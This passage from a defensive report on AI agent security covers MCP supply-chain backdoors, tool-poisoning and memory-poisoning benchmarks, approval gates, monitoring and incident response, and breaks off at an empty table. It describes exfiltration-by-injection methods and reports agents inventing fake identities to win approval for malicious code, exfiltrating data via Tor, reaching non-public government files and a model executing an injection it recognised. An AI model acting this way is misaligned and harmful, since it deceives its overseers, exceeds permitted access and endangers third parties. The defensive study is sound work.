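A fixed program tries only the routes its author thought of, so for any agent that can run commands, such as a coding agent, the company should also have a capable agent look for a way out. This test should run in a network with no real credentials and no connection to anyone else's systems. The company should also check what the two permitted connections allow. If the payment tool's server can send email, a hijacked agent might use it to pass data to an outsider without breaking any network rule.

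## Securing third-party tools, memory and messages between agents

Network rules do little to protect an agent from a malicious tool it is allowed to connect to. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, secretly copied every message to its developer. Supply chain attacks like this are one of four risks on OWASP's list that concern what an agent receives from elsewhere. The others are poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures.

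Researchers have studied these risks unevenly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers by the part of the system they address and how quickly the threat acts. Only nine of the 144 classifications were for slow-acting threats to coordination between agents, the wider tool ecosystem or governance. One person classified the papers, so the exact count is uncertain, but the shortage is large enough that a few errors would not change the overall finding.

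### A mail tool with a hidden recipient

The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports that a developer called phanpak uploaded postmark-mcp to npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, on 15 September. The package copied a genuine library for Postmark, an email delivery service. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's address.

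Postmark had no involvement and had never published its MCP server on npm. Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the backdoor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the security firm Koi also found that the earlier versions did only what was advertised. But Koi published its report on 25 September, so despite the number of versions, this record covered ten days at most.

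People downloaded the package 1,643 times before the developer deleted it. That figure may include repeat downloads by the same company and downloads that nobody used, so it doesn't measure the number of victims.

Even when the agent called the mail tool with the right recipient and text, the tool's own code added another recipient. Like the theft of Drift's tokens, the attack didn't require manipulating a model.

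### What supply chain controls prove

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and an allow list of approved tools and versions. They also refer buyers to US guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components inside a product.

Signing supports these controls. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The customer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the file and it hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the key's holder works for the company in the package's name, or that the code is harmless.

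The table applies each control to the postmark-mcp attack. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has published a test of these controls against it.

| Control | What it establishes | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of approved components | Someone at the company accepted the component | Yes, if the reviewer had asked Postmark whether the package was genuine |
| Signature | The key's holder signed exactly this file | No, because the developer could have signed the malicious version too |
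| Version pinning | The agent runs the version that the company reviewed | Yes, for a company that had pinned an earlier version |
| SBOM | Which components and versions a product contains | Only afterwards, to find affected systems |
| Hash of the tool's description | The text that the model reads has not changed | Probably not, because the added line changed how the tool sent mail |

An SBOM becomes useful once someone identifies a bad component. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded on 26 September that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. A company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for that version the same day.

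A company that pins a component and never updates it also keeps its old flaws. The agencies want components to be both approved and up to date, so someone has to review new versions regularly. A two-week wait before each update would have kept 1.0.16 out, since Koi exposed it within ten days. It would also delay security fixes, and an exception for urgent fixes would give attackers a reason to label their updates urgent.

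Remote servers are harder to pin because the supplier can change the code without the customer installing anything. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "rug pull" attacks, in which a tool's definition changes after the user has approved it. A server can also return to an older version with known weaknesses. The customer can store a hash of each tool's description and input format, and block the tool if either changes. This check doesn't detect changes to the code if the description and input format stay the same. For a tool that handles sensitive data, the customer should run a reviewed copy itself where it can.

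*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension that would add message authentication and proof of a server's capabilities to MCP. This would make impersonation harder, but a server with a proven right to send email could still add a recipient. Catching that requires testing what the tool does. For example, the company could send test messages through each new version and compare the recipients in the mail service's own log with those in the agent's call. A backdoor that activates only after a month, or only when particular words appear, could still pass this test.

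### What MCP benchmarks measure

Most MCP benchmarks test a different attack, tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description, input format or results. The largest recent study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios. It ran them with 11 software kits for building agents and with OpenAI's interface alone, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

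In each test, the agent connected to an honest server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. The user asked for something harmless. In a typical scenario, the malicious tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and send it to the attacker's address. The researchers planted a secret in the file and ran a server at that address to record what arrived.

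Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the tests that gave a result, but the planted secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 tests, or 2.8 per cent. The lower figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the other successes the agent called one of the attacker's own tools, which recorded the call but made no web request. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in that call.

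The attack success rate depended heavily on the model. It was 0.4 per cent against Claude Fable 5, 12.4 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 per cent against Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it described the attack as a prompt injection and carried it out anyway.

The kits mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups, including the one with no kit, had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. None of the kits checked descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, because it blocks the registration of a second tool with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. Any team can copy that rule and test it by trying to register a duplicate name.

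*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting attack success rates from 0 per cent for Claude Desktop to 100 per cent for Cursor across seven MCP clients. However, those clients are finished applications that may differ in their models and approval screens as well as their code, and the study used only four kinds of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through different kits, which better isolates the effect of the software.

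The paper also presents a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they referred to another tool for a legitimate reason. It missed attacks that arrived in a tool's results, looked like policy statements or used another language. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

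The benchmark is fixed and its attacks came from published techniques, so newer models may have been trained on similar ones. The researchers didn't adapt the attacks to each model or measure how well the agents worked without an attack. The low scores for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but they don't show what a persistent attacker could do.

### Promotional descriptions and extra inputs

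The agencies tell developers to describe tools in a consistent format without persuasive language, because models choose persuasively described tools more often. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. It tests ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 attack cases built from real tools. Attacks succeeded 40.35 per cent of the time on average.

In some cases, the attacker copied a legitimate tool and added a sentence such as "This is the best tool in the world." If the agent chose the copy, it received a false error message containing harmful instructions. This combination succeeded 30.4 per cent of the time. When the attacker instead gave the copy a name similar to the legitimate tool's, the same error message succeeded 14.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two attacks differ in more than the promotional sentence, but it supports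 the agencies' advice.

A company can go further and write its own short description of each tool for the model to read. This keeps the supplier's description, including any advertising or instructions in it, out of the model's context. The company has to maintain these descriptions, and it still needs to check the tools' results separately.

In the benchmark's most successful single attack, a tool requested an input it didn't need, such as the name of the model, and agents supplied it 76.5 per cent of the time. For the procurement agent, this could be a delivery tracker that requests the supplier's agreed price along with the order number. Software can prevent this by sending only the inputs that a reviewer has approved for that tool.

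Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models were more vulnerable no longer holds generally. In the 2026 study, the newer Claude models were far more resistant than the older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was less resistant than its predecessor.

### Who should check the tools

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely downloaded kit in the study, said its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft and deepset replied that their products treat MCP servers as trusted, though deepset agreed to explain the implications in its documentation.

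Each of these positions is defensible, since a library's developers can't know which servers a customer trusts, but together they leave the checks to the organisation that deploys the agent. That organisation may assume its software already does them. A procurement contract or design document should therefore state who reviews each server, who stores the hashes and who approves changes.

Mechanisms for proving origin and detecting changes already exist for supply chain risk. The main thing missing is a benchmark for malicious code. The poisoning benchmarks measure whether hostile text misleads a model, so they don't show how often a review would catch a malicious line like the one in postmark-mcp. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) helps with a related problem by including tools whose behaviour changes between versions, which only one of the five other benchmarks in its comparison covered.

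### How a false memory lasts

An agent's memory persists after a session ends, unlike its context. Suppose a supplier called Brightdesk emails the procurement agent about a delivery and also writes that the company's buyers have made Brightdesk their preferred supplier for monitors. The agent summarises the session and saves "Preferred supplier for monitors: Brightdesk" to memory.

Three weeks later, another buyer asks for ten monitors. The agent searches its memory, finds the entry and orders from Brightdesk at a higher price. An input filter doesn't help in this session, because the email is no longer in the input and the entry looks like the company's own policy. If Brightdesk is an approved supplier and the price is within budget, the order also passes the permission checks.

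Companies may already be planting recommendations in assistants' memories. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* describes a Microsoft report from February 2026 on 50 attempts to do this over 60 days. It refers to attempts "at 31 companies", but also says that legitimate companies use the technique for marketing, so the 31 may be the senders and not the targets.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary, recommends checking what agents write to memory, separating users' memories, scoring entries by source and letting unverified entries decay. OWASP has also released Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool that labels entries by source and can restore an earlier snapshot. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* dates the release to 1 June 2026. The tests in the table are illustrative.

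| Control | How it works | A test it could fail | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Each entry records its sources, and a summary takes the lowest trust level among them | Save a note from an outside email, start a new session and check the label | Errors from trusted sources |
| Write permission | Software stores supplier preferences only after a buyer confirms them | Try to save a preference from an email | A buyer who confirms a false entry |
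| Separate memories | One buyer's entries don't appear in another's sessions | Save an entry as one buyer and search for it as another | The first buyer's later sessions |
| Expiry | Software deletes unconfirmed entries after 30 days | Move the clock forward and search again | Harm within the 30 days |
| Rollback | An administrator restores an earlier snapshot | Plant an entry, restore the snapshot and search | Copies in other systems and orders already placed |

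Source labels matter most, because the other controls rely on them to identify which entries to distrust. They are also easy to lose. If the agent summarises an outsider's claim and the software labels the summary "written by agent", the claim becomes trusted. Rollback requires knowing when the false entry was saved, and it also deletes any useful entries saved since then.

The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's use of memory and keeping a way to restore known-good behaviour. They don't specify who may write to memory or how long entries should last, so a company could follow their advice and still store the Brightdesk claim permanently.

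### What memory experiments show

Chu reports that an attack called MINJA planted malicious records in agents' memories 98.2 per cent of the time. The attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries and needs no direct access to the memory store. This is strong evidence that restricting access to the database isn't enough. But the figure measures how often records were planted, and a planted record does harm only if the agent later retrieves and acts on it.

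In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, memory poisoning succeeded in 118 of 1,025 cases, or 11.5 per cent. Each test used a single user request, so the result doesn't measure what happens when another user returns weeks later. It therefore can't be compared with the MINJA figure.

Agent Memory Guard comes with its own small benchmark of 40 attacks, which *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)* says the developer chose by hand. The attacks make reasonable regression tests, but even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent. Attackers can also read the detection rules, which are open source.

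Among the papers in the survey, which ran to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests memory poisoning across sessions. A company can build a small one by planting the false Brightdesk entry in one session, making 100 ordinary purchase requests in new sessions, and comparing the orders with those from an agent with a clean memory. It should repeat the test after one, ten and 50 intervening sessions, since later entries may bury the false one or repeat it.

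### Genuine messages with false content

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. The agencies recommend authenticating these exchanges, for instance with mutual TLS, and checking each message for integrity and freshness. A tester can send an altered message, a repeat of an earlier message and a message from an unregistered agent. The receiving agent's software should reject all three.

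These checks establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. If a supplier's website gives a research agent a false price, the agent will send that price under its own valid identity. In the job-applicant attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated, all the agents were also genuine.

Multi-CaMeL solves part of this problem by separating data from instructions, which keeps planted text from becoming a new instruction. It does not correct false information in the data, such as a false price.

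MultiAgentDojo, the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, is a larger test of attacks that pass between agents than Shaikh and Montaruli's study, but it covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 16 successes in 120 tests of injection across agents (13.3 per cent) and acknowledge that their study underrepresents delegation between agents.

The mechanisms and tests for authentication are adequate for dealing with insecure messages. There is a promising mechanism for defending against planted instructions, and an early benchmark. Mechanisms and benchmarks for plausible but false facts are both weak, and the best available protection is to confirm important facts with an independent source.

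### How errors spread

A false price can cause a cascading failure if a budgeting agent uses it in a forecast and a purchasing agent then relies on the forecast. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a small fault in how agents divide their work leads them to keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some calls fail, an agent invents the missing results, and others accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which spreads false information further.

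A simple calculation shows why checks between agents matter. Suppose each misled agent sends a false claim to four others, and each recipient has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it:

4 × 0.30 = 1.2 newly misled agents

Since each misled agent misleads more than one other on average, the error tends to spread until there are no agents left to mislead. If a check at each handoff cuts acceptance to 20 per cent, each misled agent misleads only 0.8 others on average, and the error usually dies out after misleading an average of five agents, including the first. These figures assume that every message reaches an agent that hasn't already received the claim. Copies of one model may also accept or reject a claim together, in which case the error spreads to either almost no agents or almost all of them, and the average doesn't show this.

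The agencies recommend containing such failures with measures including rate limits, isolation, automatic restrictions after unexpected behaviour, and chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system. These methods are established, and a team can test that a limit takes effect. Rate limits work well against runaway loops, but they don't stop an agent from passing on a false price, because that takes only one message.

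Here too, the main thing missing is a benchmark. Attack success rates don't measure how many agents repeated an error or how long the system took to recover. A company could measure both by giving one agent a false stock level in a test environment, then counting the agents that use it and the actions they take before a control stops them.

### When agents vote

The agencies also recommend "consensus controls". Several agents approve an action of moderate risk, and high-stakes actions need a person's approval as well. Suppose three agents review each payment and each wrongly approves 10 per cent of fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly approve:

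3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

Three copies of one model that read the same invoice are unlikely to make independent mistakes. At worst their mistakes are identical, and the vote still approves 10 per cent of the frauds, the same share as a single copy would.

Using models from different developers should help, but perhaps less than expected, because many of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition also worked on other models. The agencies warn in their account of rogue agents that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms, but their advice on voting doesn't mention independence.

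Giving the reviewers different evidence is likely to help more. One reviewer could compare the invoice with the purchase request, another could see only the warehouse's delivery record, and ordinary software could check the bank account. A forged invoice would then have to agree with records that the forger can't change. Requiring all the reviewers to agree catches more fraud than a majority vote, but it blocks more honest payments. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of honest payments, about 14 per cent will be held up.

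Voting is easy to build, but evidence is missing on how often the reviewers fail together. A team can measure this as it would for layered defences, by testing the other reviewers on frauds that fooled the first. If the others approve nearly all of these frauds, the vote adds almost no protection.

### Looking for hazards in the whole system

Some failures occur even when every component works as intended and no attacker is involved. Suppose a stock agent sees that headsets haven't arrived and requests more. The procurement agent places a second order because the request is valid and within budget. But the first delivery was only late, so the company ends up with twice as many headsets as it needs.

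For problems like this, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as paying for goods the company doesn't need, then diagram who controls what and what information each controller receives. In this case, the stock agent influences the procurement agent, which controls orders, but neither receives reliable information about late deliveries.

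Next, the analysts ask how each action could be unsafe. The method uses four categories:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The agent doesn't cancel an order after a fraud warning |
| It acts when it shouldn't | The agent orders headsets that are already on their way |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms delivery |
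| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps reordering after the shelves are full |

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action, including false feedback and deliberate interference. The second order could result from a late delivery, a false memory or an attacker who controls the tracker. All three lead to the same requirement, that the agent must check for open orders before placing another. Software can enforce this requirement, and a conformance test can confirm that it does. The agencies also recommend a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for tracing the causes of an incident.

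The argument for STPA-Sec is good, since component tests would have missed the headset problem. But the agencies cite general material on the method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and no trial on AI agents. A useful trial would have two teams analyse the same agent, one with STPA-Sec and the other with an ordinary threat model, and compare the hazards they found with the failures that later occurred. STPA-Sec also depends on an accurate diagram of who controls what, which is hard to keep up to date when agents can create sub-agents or choose new tools while running.

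## Human approval, monitoring and incident response

A filter can miss planted text, and an agent can misuse access it was properly given. For these cases, the guidance relies mostly on people to approve risky actions, notice harmful ones and stop an agent that has gone wrong. Software can enforce part of this work, and a team can test that part easily, but how well people do the rest is much harder to establish.

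### Which actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, text that leads an agent to request a payment could also lead it to treat the payment as needing no approval. The six agencies advise organisations to classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The treatments below are illustrative and apply to the procurement agent.

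| Action | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the supplier catalogue | Little harm | Log it |
| Order goods worth less than $5,000 that match a purchase request | The company can usually cancel the order | Allow it, and check a sample each week |
| Pay more than $5,000 | The company may not get the money back | A buyer approves the exact recipient and amount |
| Amend a contract | The new terms may bind the company | A buyer approves the exact text |
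| Delete log records | Investigators lose evidence | Hold the request until someone outside the purchasing team approves it |

The last row follows the agencies' advice to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. Software should classify each call from its contents, because an agent that labels its own calls might describe a payment as a catalogue update.

### What the reviewer sees

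A buyer can't check an agent's payment from a message like "Northgate, for monitors, as agreed". The approval screen should take the recipient, account number and amount from the call the finance system will carry out, and show them beside the purchase request and delivery record. It should also flag warning signs, such as an account the company has never paid before. The screen can include the agent's explanation if it is labelled as the agent's.

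An agent may try to influence the reviewer in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the human maintainer to approve it. A buyer who receives a supporting message from a "colleague" should therefore confirm it through a channel the agent can't write to.

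The procurement company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, under which an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person. If the software approved requests automatically after an hour, an attacker could send them at night. The company could pass an unanswered request to a second buyer after 30 minutes and refuse it after four hours, although it would then pay some invoices late. It should also limit how often the agent can repeat a refused request, since a tired buyer might eventually approve it.

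### The gate and the reviewer's judgement

The approval gate is the software that holds an action until someone approves it. The procurement agent's conformance test already covers attempts to skip, alter or reuse an approval, and the company should add cases where a request times out or the approver lacks the right to approve it. But the gate would pass all of these tests even if the buyers approved every request without reading it.

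Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many harmless ones. Limited time is part of the problem. A buyer who spends 30 minutes a day on approvals can give each of ten requests three minutes, but each of 120 only 15 seconds.

The agencies recommend human approval but give no figures on how often reviewers approve requests or catch harmful ones. An organisation can't judge a reviewer by approval rate alone, because one who approves 99 per cent of requests may be careless or may be overseeing an agent that rarely makes a harmful request. The better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses.

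The company can estimate its catch rate by mixing 60 false requests into three months of ordinary ones, after making sure that the finance system will never pay the false ones. If the buyers refuse 45, the catch rate is 75 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 63 to 84 per cent. The company should also count the honest requests that buyers refuse, and compare results on busy and quiet days, because a lower catch rate on busy days would be evidence of fatigue. The estimate may still be too high, because buyers who know they are being tested, or who see false requests often, will probably be more alert than usual.

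Reducing the number of approval requests leaves people more time for each one. Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, reduces the number of requests, but their tests measured how many tasks an agent could finish without approval, not whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. A sandbox can also reduce requests, because commands that can't affect anything outside it don't need individual approval.

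Another option is to let a second model approve routine requests. If it handled 180 of 200 requests a day, the buyers would review only 20, but they would never see a harmful request that the model wrongly approved. The company should therefore plant false requests among the 180 as well, and report the model's catch rate separately from the buyers'.

### What the logs must contain

People will sometimes approve the wrong action, and most actions won't need approval, so the company also needs records. In one of the agencies' scenarios, several agents work together on tasks such as approving payments. Decisions are spread across planning, retrieval and execution agents, and when an error occurs, the logs are too fragmented to show which agent caused it.

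Infosecurity Magazine recommends keeping evidence of who an agent is, what it was allowed to do, why the system allowed a particular action and what the agent had read beforehand. An investigator also needs to know what the action did and which calls the system refused. The examples below are for a disputed payment.

| Question | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's identity, its owner and the user it acted for | The procurement agent, for a named buyer |
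| What could it do at that moment? | The permissions and token scope in force | Payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers |
| Why did the system allow it? | The decision, the policy version, the inputs and any human approval | Allowed under version 12, with no approval needed |
| What had it read? | Each source, when the agent retrieved it and which agent used it | A tracker update from 09:14 and a message from the stock agent |
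| What happened? | The exact call and the record in the system it changed | $4,200 left the account at 09:16 |
| What did it fail to do? | Refused calls and the reasons | A $9,000 payment at 09:15, refused for lack of approval |

The refused call matters because it suggests that the agent tried a smaller payment after failing to make a larger one. All six records should carry the same task identifier, which each agent and tool passes on to the next. Without it, investigators have to match records by time, which is difficult when several agents make many calls a second.

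The agent shouldn't be the only source of these records. The agencies warn that tools may work outside the system's monitoring boundary and recommend several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs. In the postmark-mcp attack, for example, the mail service's log could have exposed the hidden recipient.

Complete logs can be too large for anyone to read. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the research organisations METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents in the July Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than 580 hours to read them. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging, which could mean storing each document once and referring to it by its hash. Logs of everything an agent reads also contain personal and confidential data. The National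 Law Review advises organisations to reconcile evidence rules with their privacy and retention duties before an incident.

A company can test its logs by giving the records of one completed run to an engineer who didn't build the agent. The engineer should be able to list the steps, sources and permissions within an hour, and a colleague can compare that list with what happened. The logs will show what the agent read before it acted, but not which text caused the action. To investigate the cause, the team could rerun the task many times in a test environment, with and without the suspect document.

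### Detecting anomalies and goal drift

Software has to read most of the logs, and can look for unusual behaviour in two main ways. A rule describes something that should never happen, such as the agent connecting to an unknown address. A behavioural baseline describes what usually happens, such as 20 to 40 payments a day during office hours, and the software raises an alert when the agent departs from it. The agencies recommend using both to trigger alerts or pauses.

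Monitoring rules work best when the forbidden behaviour has no innocent explanation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK AI Security Institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that its staff contained the incident within an hour. Canaries work on the same principle because they are decoys, such as fake supplier records, that no legitimate task would touch.

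Baselines can catch attacks that nobody foresaw, but they miss harm that looks ordinary. The agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. A forged invoice for a typical amount from a known supplier would also look normal. If an attack is already under way while the software learns the baseline, the software will treat the attack as normal.

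The procurement agent's software checks each call against an approved request, which can miss goal drift that develops over many tasks. Suppose the false memory about Brightdesk leads the agent to increase that supplier's share of monitor orders from 20 to 90 per cent in two months. Every order matches a purchase request, but software that tracks the share could raise an alert after a few weeks. A buyer would then have to find out why the share rose, since Brightdesk might just have cut its prices.

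The agencies also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. For example, monitoring software can detect when an agent writes that it will compare three suppliers but requests a price from only one. This check misses harmful choices for which the agent gives an honest-sounding reason.

The agencies name no benchmark for detecting goal drift in deployed agents, and none of the agent benchmarks described in earlier sections tests it. Those benchmarks mostly score whether one attack succeeds, usually within a single task. A useful benchmark would contain months of ordinary work, with a labelled point at which the agent starts to drift. It would count the harmful actions that occur before the alert and the false alarms the detector raises in a normal month. A company could build a small version by adding gradual changes to its own recorded purchases.

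### Why most alerts can be false

Monitors have the same false-alarm problem as injection filters, often on a larger scale. Suppose agents take a million actions in a month and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones:

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 834 hours, or roughly five people working full time. The reviewers will also suffer from fatigue, because almost every alert they check is harmless.

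Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last harmful action, as these other detectors show for the same million actions.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

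The detector in the bottom row misses half of the harmful actions, but one person could check all its alerts in just over an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each missed action does.

The company can also keep the original detector and apply it to fewer actions, such as only payments. If 2,000 of the million actions are payments, and all ten harmful actions are among them, the detector produces about 20 false alerts instead of 10,000. A third of the alerts are then real, but the detector would miss any harmful action that isn't a payment.

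Buyers of monitoring products should therefore ask how many false alerts to expect each day at their own volume of actions. They can't work this out from a detection rate alone, or from a test in which half the examples are attacks.

### The October 2026 incident practices

The main US guidance on what to do after an alert is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA is the civilian cyber security agency. Both also helped write the May guidance. The ten practices are voluntary. The table uses the document's titles, slightly shortened, and the details of the later practices come mainly from the National Law Review's summary.

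| Stage | Practice | One thing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Run drills, and open a channel for reports from affected outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Place canaries where only an agent outside its bounds would find them |
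| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials it accessed |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
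| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Give timelines and transcripts to the victims' responders |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties, and volunteer information on near-misses |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details where appropriate |

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Their response practices also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company can test the outage policy by switching off a monitor and checking whether the agent stops.

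The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. The three agencies would probably call it a control incident if the procurement agent made an unauthorised payment without being told to, but they would not treat an injection as the primary cause of one if planted text made the agent pay a stranger.

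Responders may not know at first what caused an incident. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) builds an exercise around this uncertainty. In its fictional company, a support agent starts changing the records of 19 customers, using a credential that nobody had added to the 90-day renewal list. The agent may be faulty, a customer may have tricked it through a support ticket, or an outsider may have its key. The team has to act before it knows which, but most of the early steps are the same in all three cases. It can stop the agent, revoke the credential and save the evidence before it classifies the incident.

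### Do the practices neglect victims?

Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed. He is right that they aren't written for a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered. The monitoring practices cover the operator's model, the software around it, the host machine and the operator's network. A victim would need other evidence, such as its own records of logins and token use.

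The document may take the operator's perspective partly because of who advised on it. Members of a NIST consortium task group gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents.

The document does address victims. Practice 2 includes a channel for them to report incidents, and Practice 8 covers notifying them, including third parties that were not the agent's final target. The focus on operators is also reasonable because they hold evidence that victims lack. For example, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

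The bigger weakness is that the practices are voluntary, so victims can't rely on hearing from the operator unless a law or contract requires it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. The practices came out more than a month after that notice.

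Possible victims should therefore make their own preparations. SANS provides a self-check on whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The National Law Review also advises reviewing the notice and cooperation terms in contracts with model developers. Those terms could set a deadline for notification, but this would help only organisations that have a contract with the developer.

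NIST plans further work on these gaps. Its 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering a two-part update to its incident response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

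### Rehearsing and timing the response

Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can respond, as MeriTalk reports. The cost of a delay is easy to estimate:

maximum loss = minutes until the agent stops × payments per minute × limit per payment

If the procurement agent can make two payments a minute of up to $5,000 each, and the company needs 15 minutes to detect a problem and stop the agent, the maximum loss is $150,000. Cutting the delay to five minutes would reduce the maximum loss to $50,000. A daily limit of $20,000 on payments without approval would reduce it further without anyone having to respond faster.

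An automatic stop is faster than waiting for a person to act, but a detector with many false alarms would keep interrupting legitimate work. The company could reserve automatic stops for signals that have few innocent explanations, such as contact with a canary, and send other alerts to a person.

The procurement company should also decide in advance what to stop during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at AWS, recommends a containment decision tree that sets out which parts a team can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends listing every role, key, service account and delegation token beforehand, because a team can't revoke a credential it doesn't know about. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't establish the scope of an incident may suspend far more than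 they need to. The procurement company could first block payments and orders while letting the agent keep answering questions about deliveries.

Discussion exercises are a cheap way to find gaps in such a plan. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A discussion can show that nobody knows who is allowed to stop the agent, but the company needs a timed exercise in a test environment to check that the stop button works.

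| Exercise | Start the clock when | Stop the clock when | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
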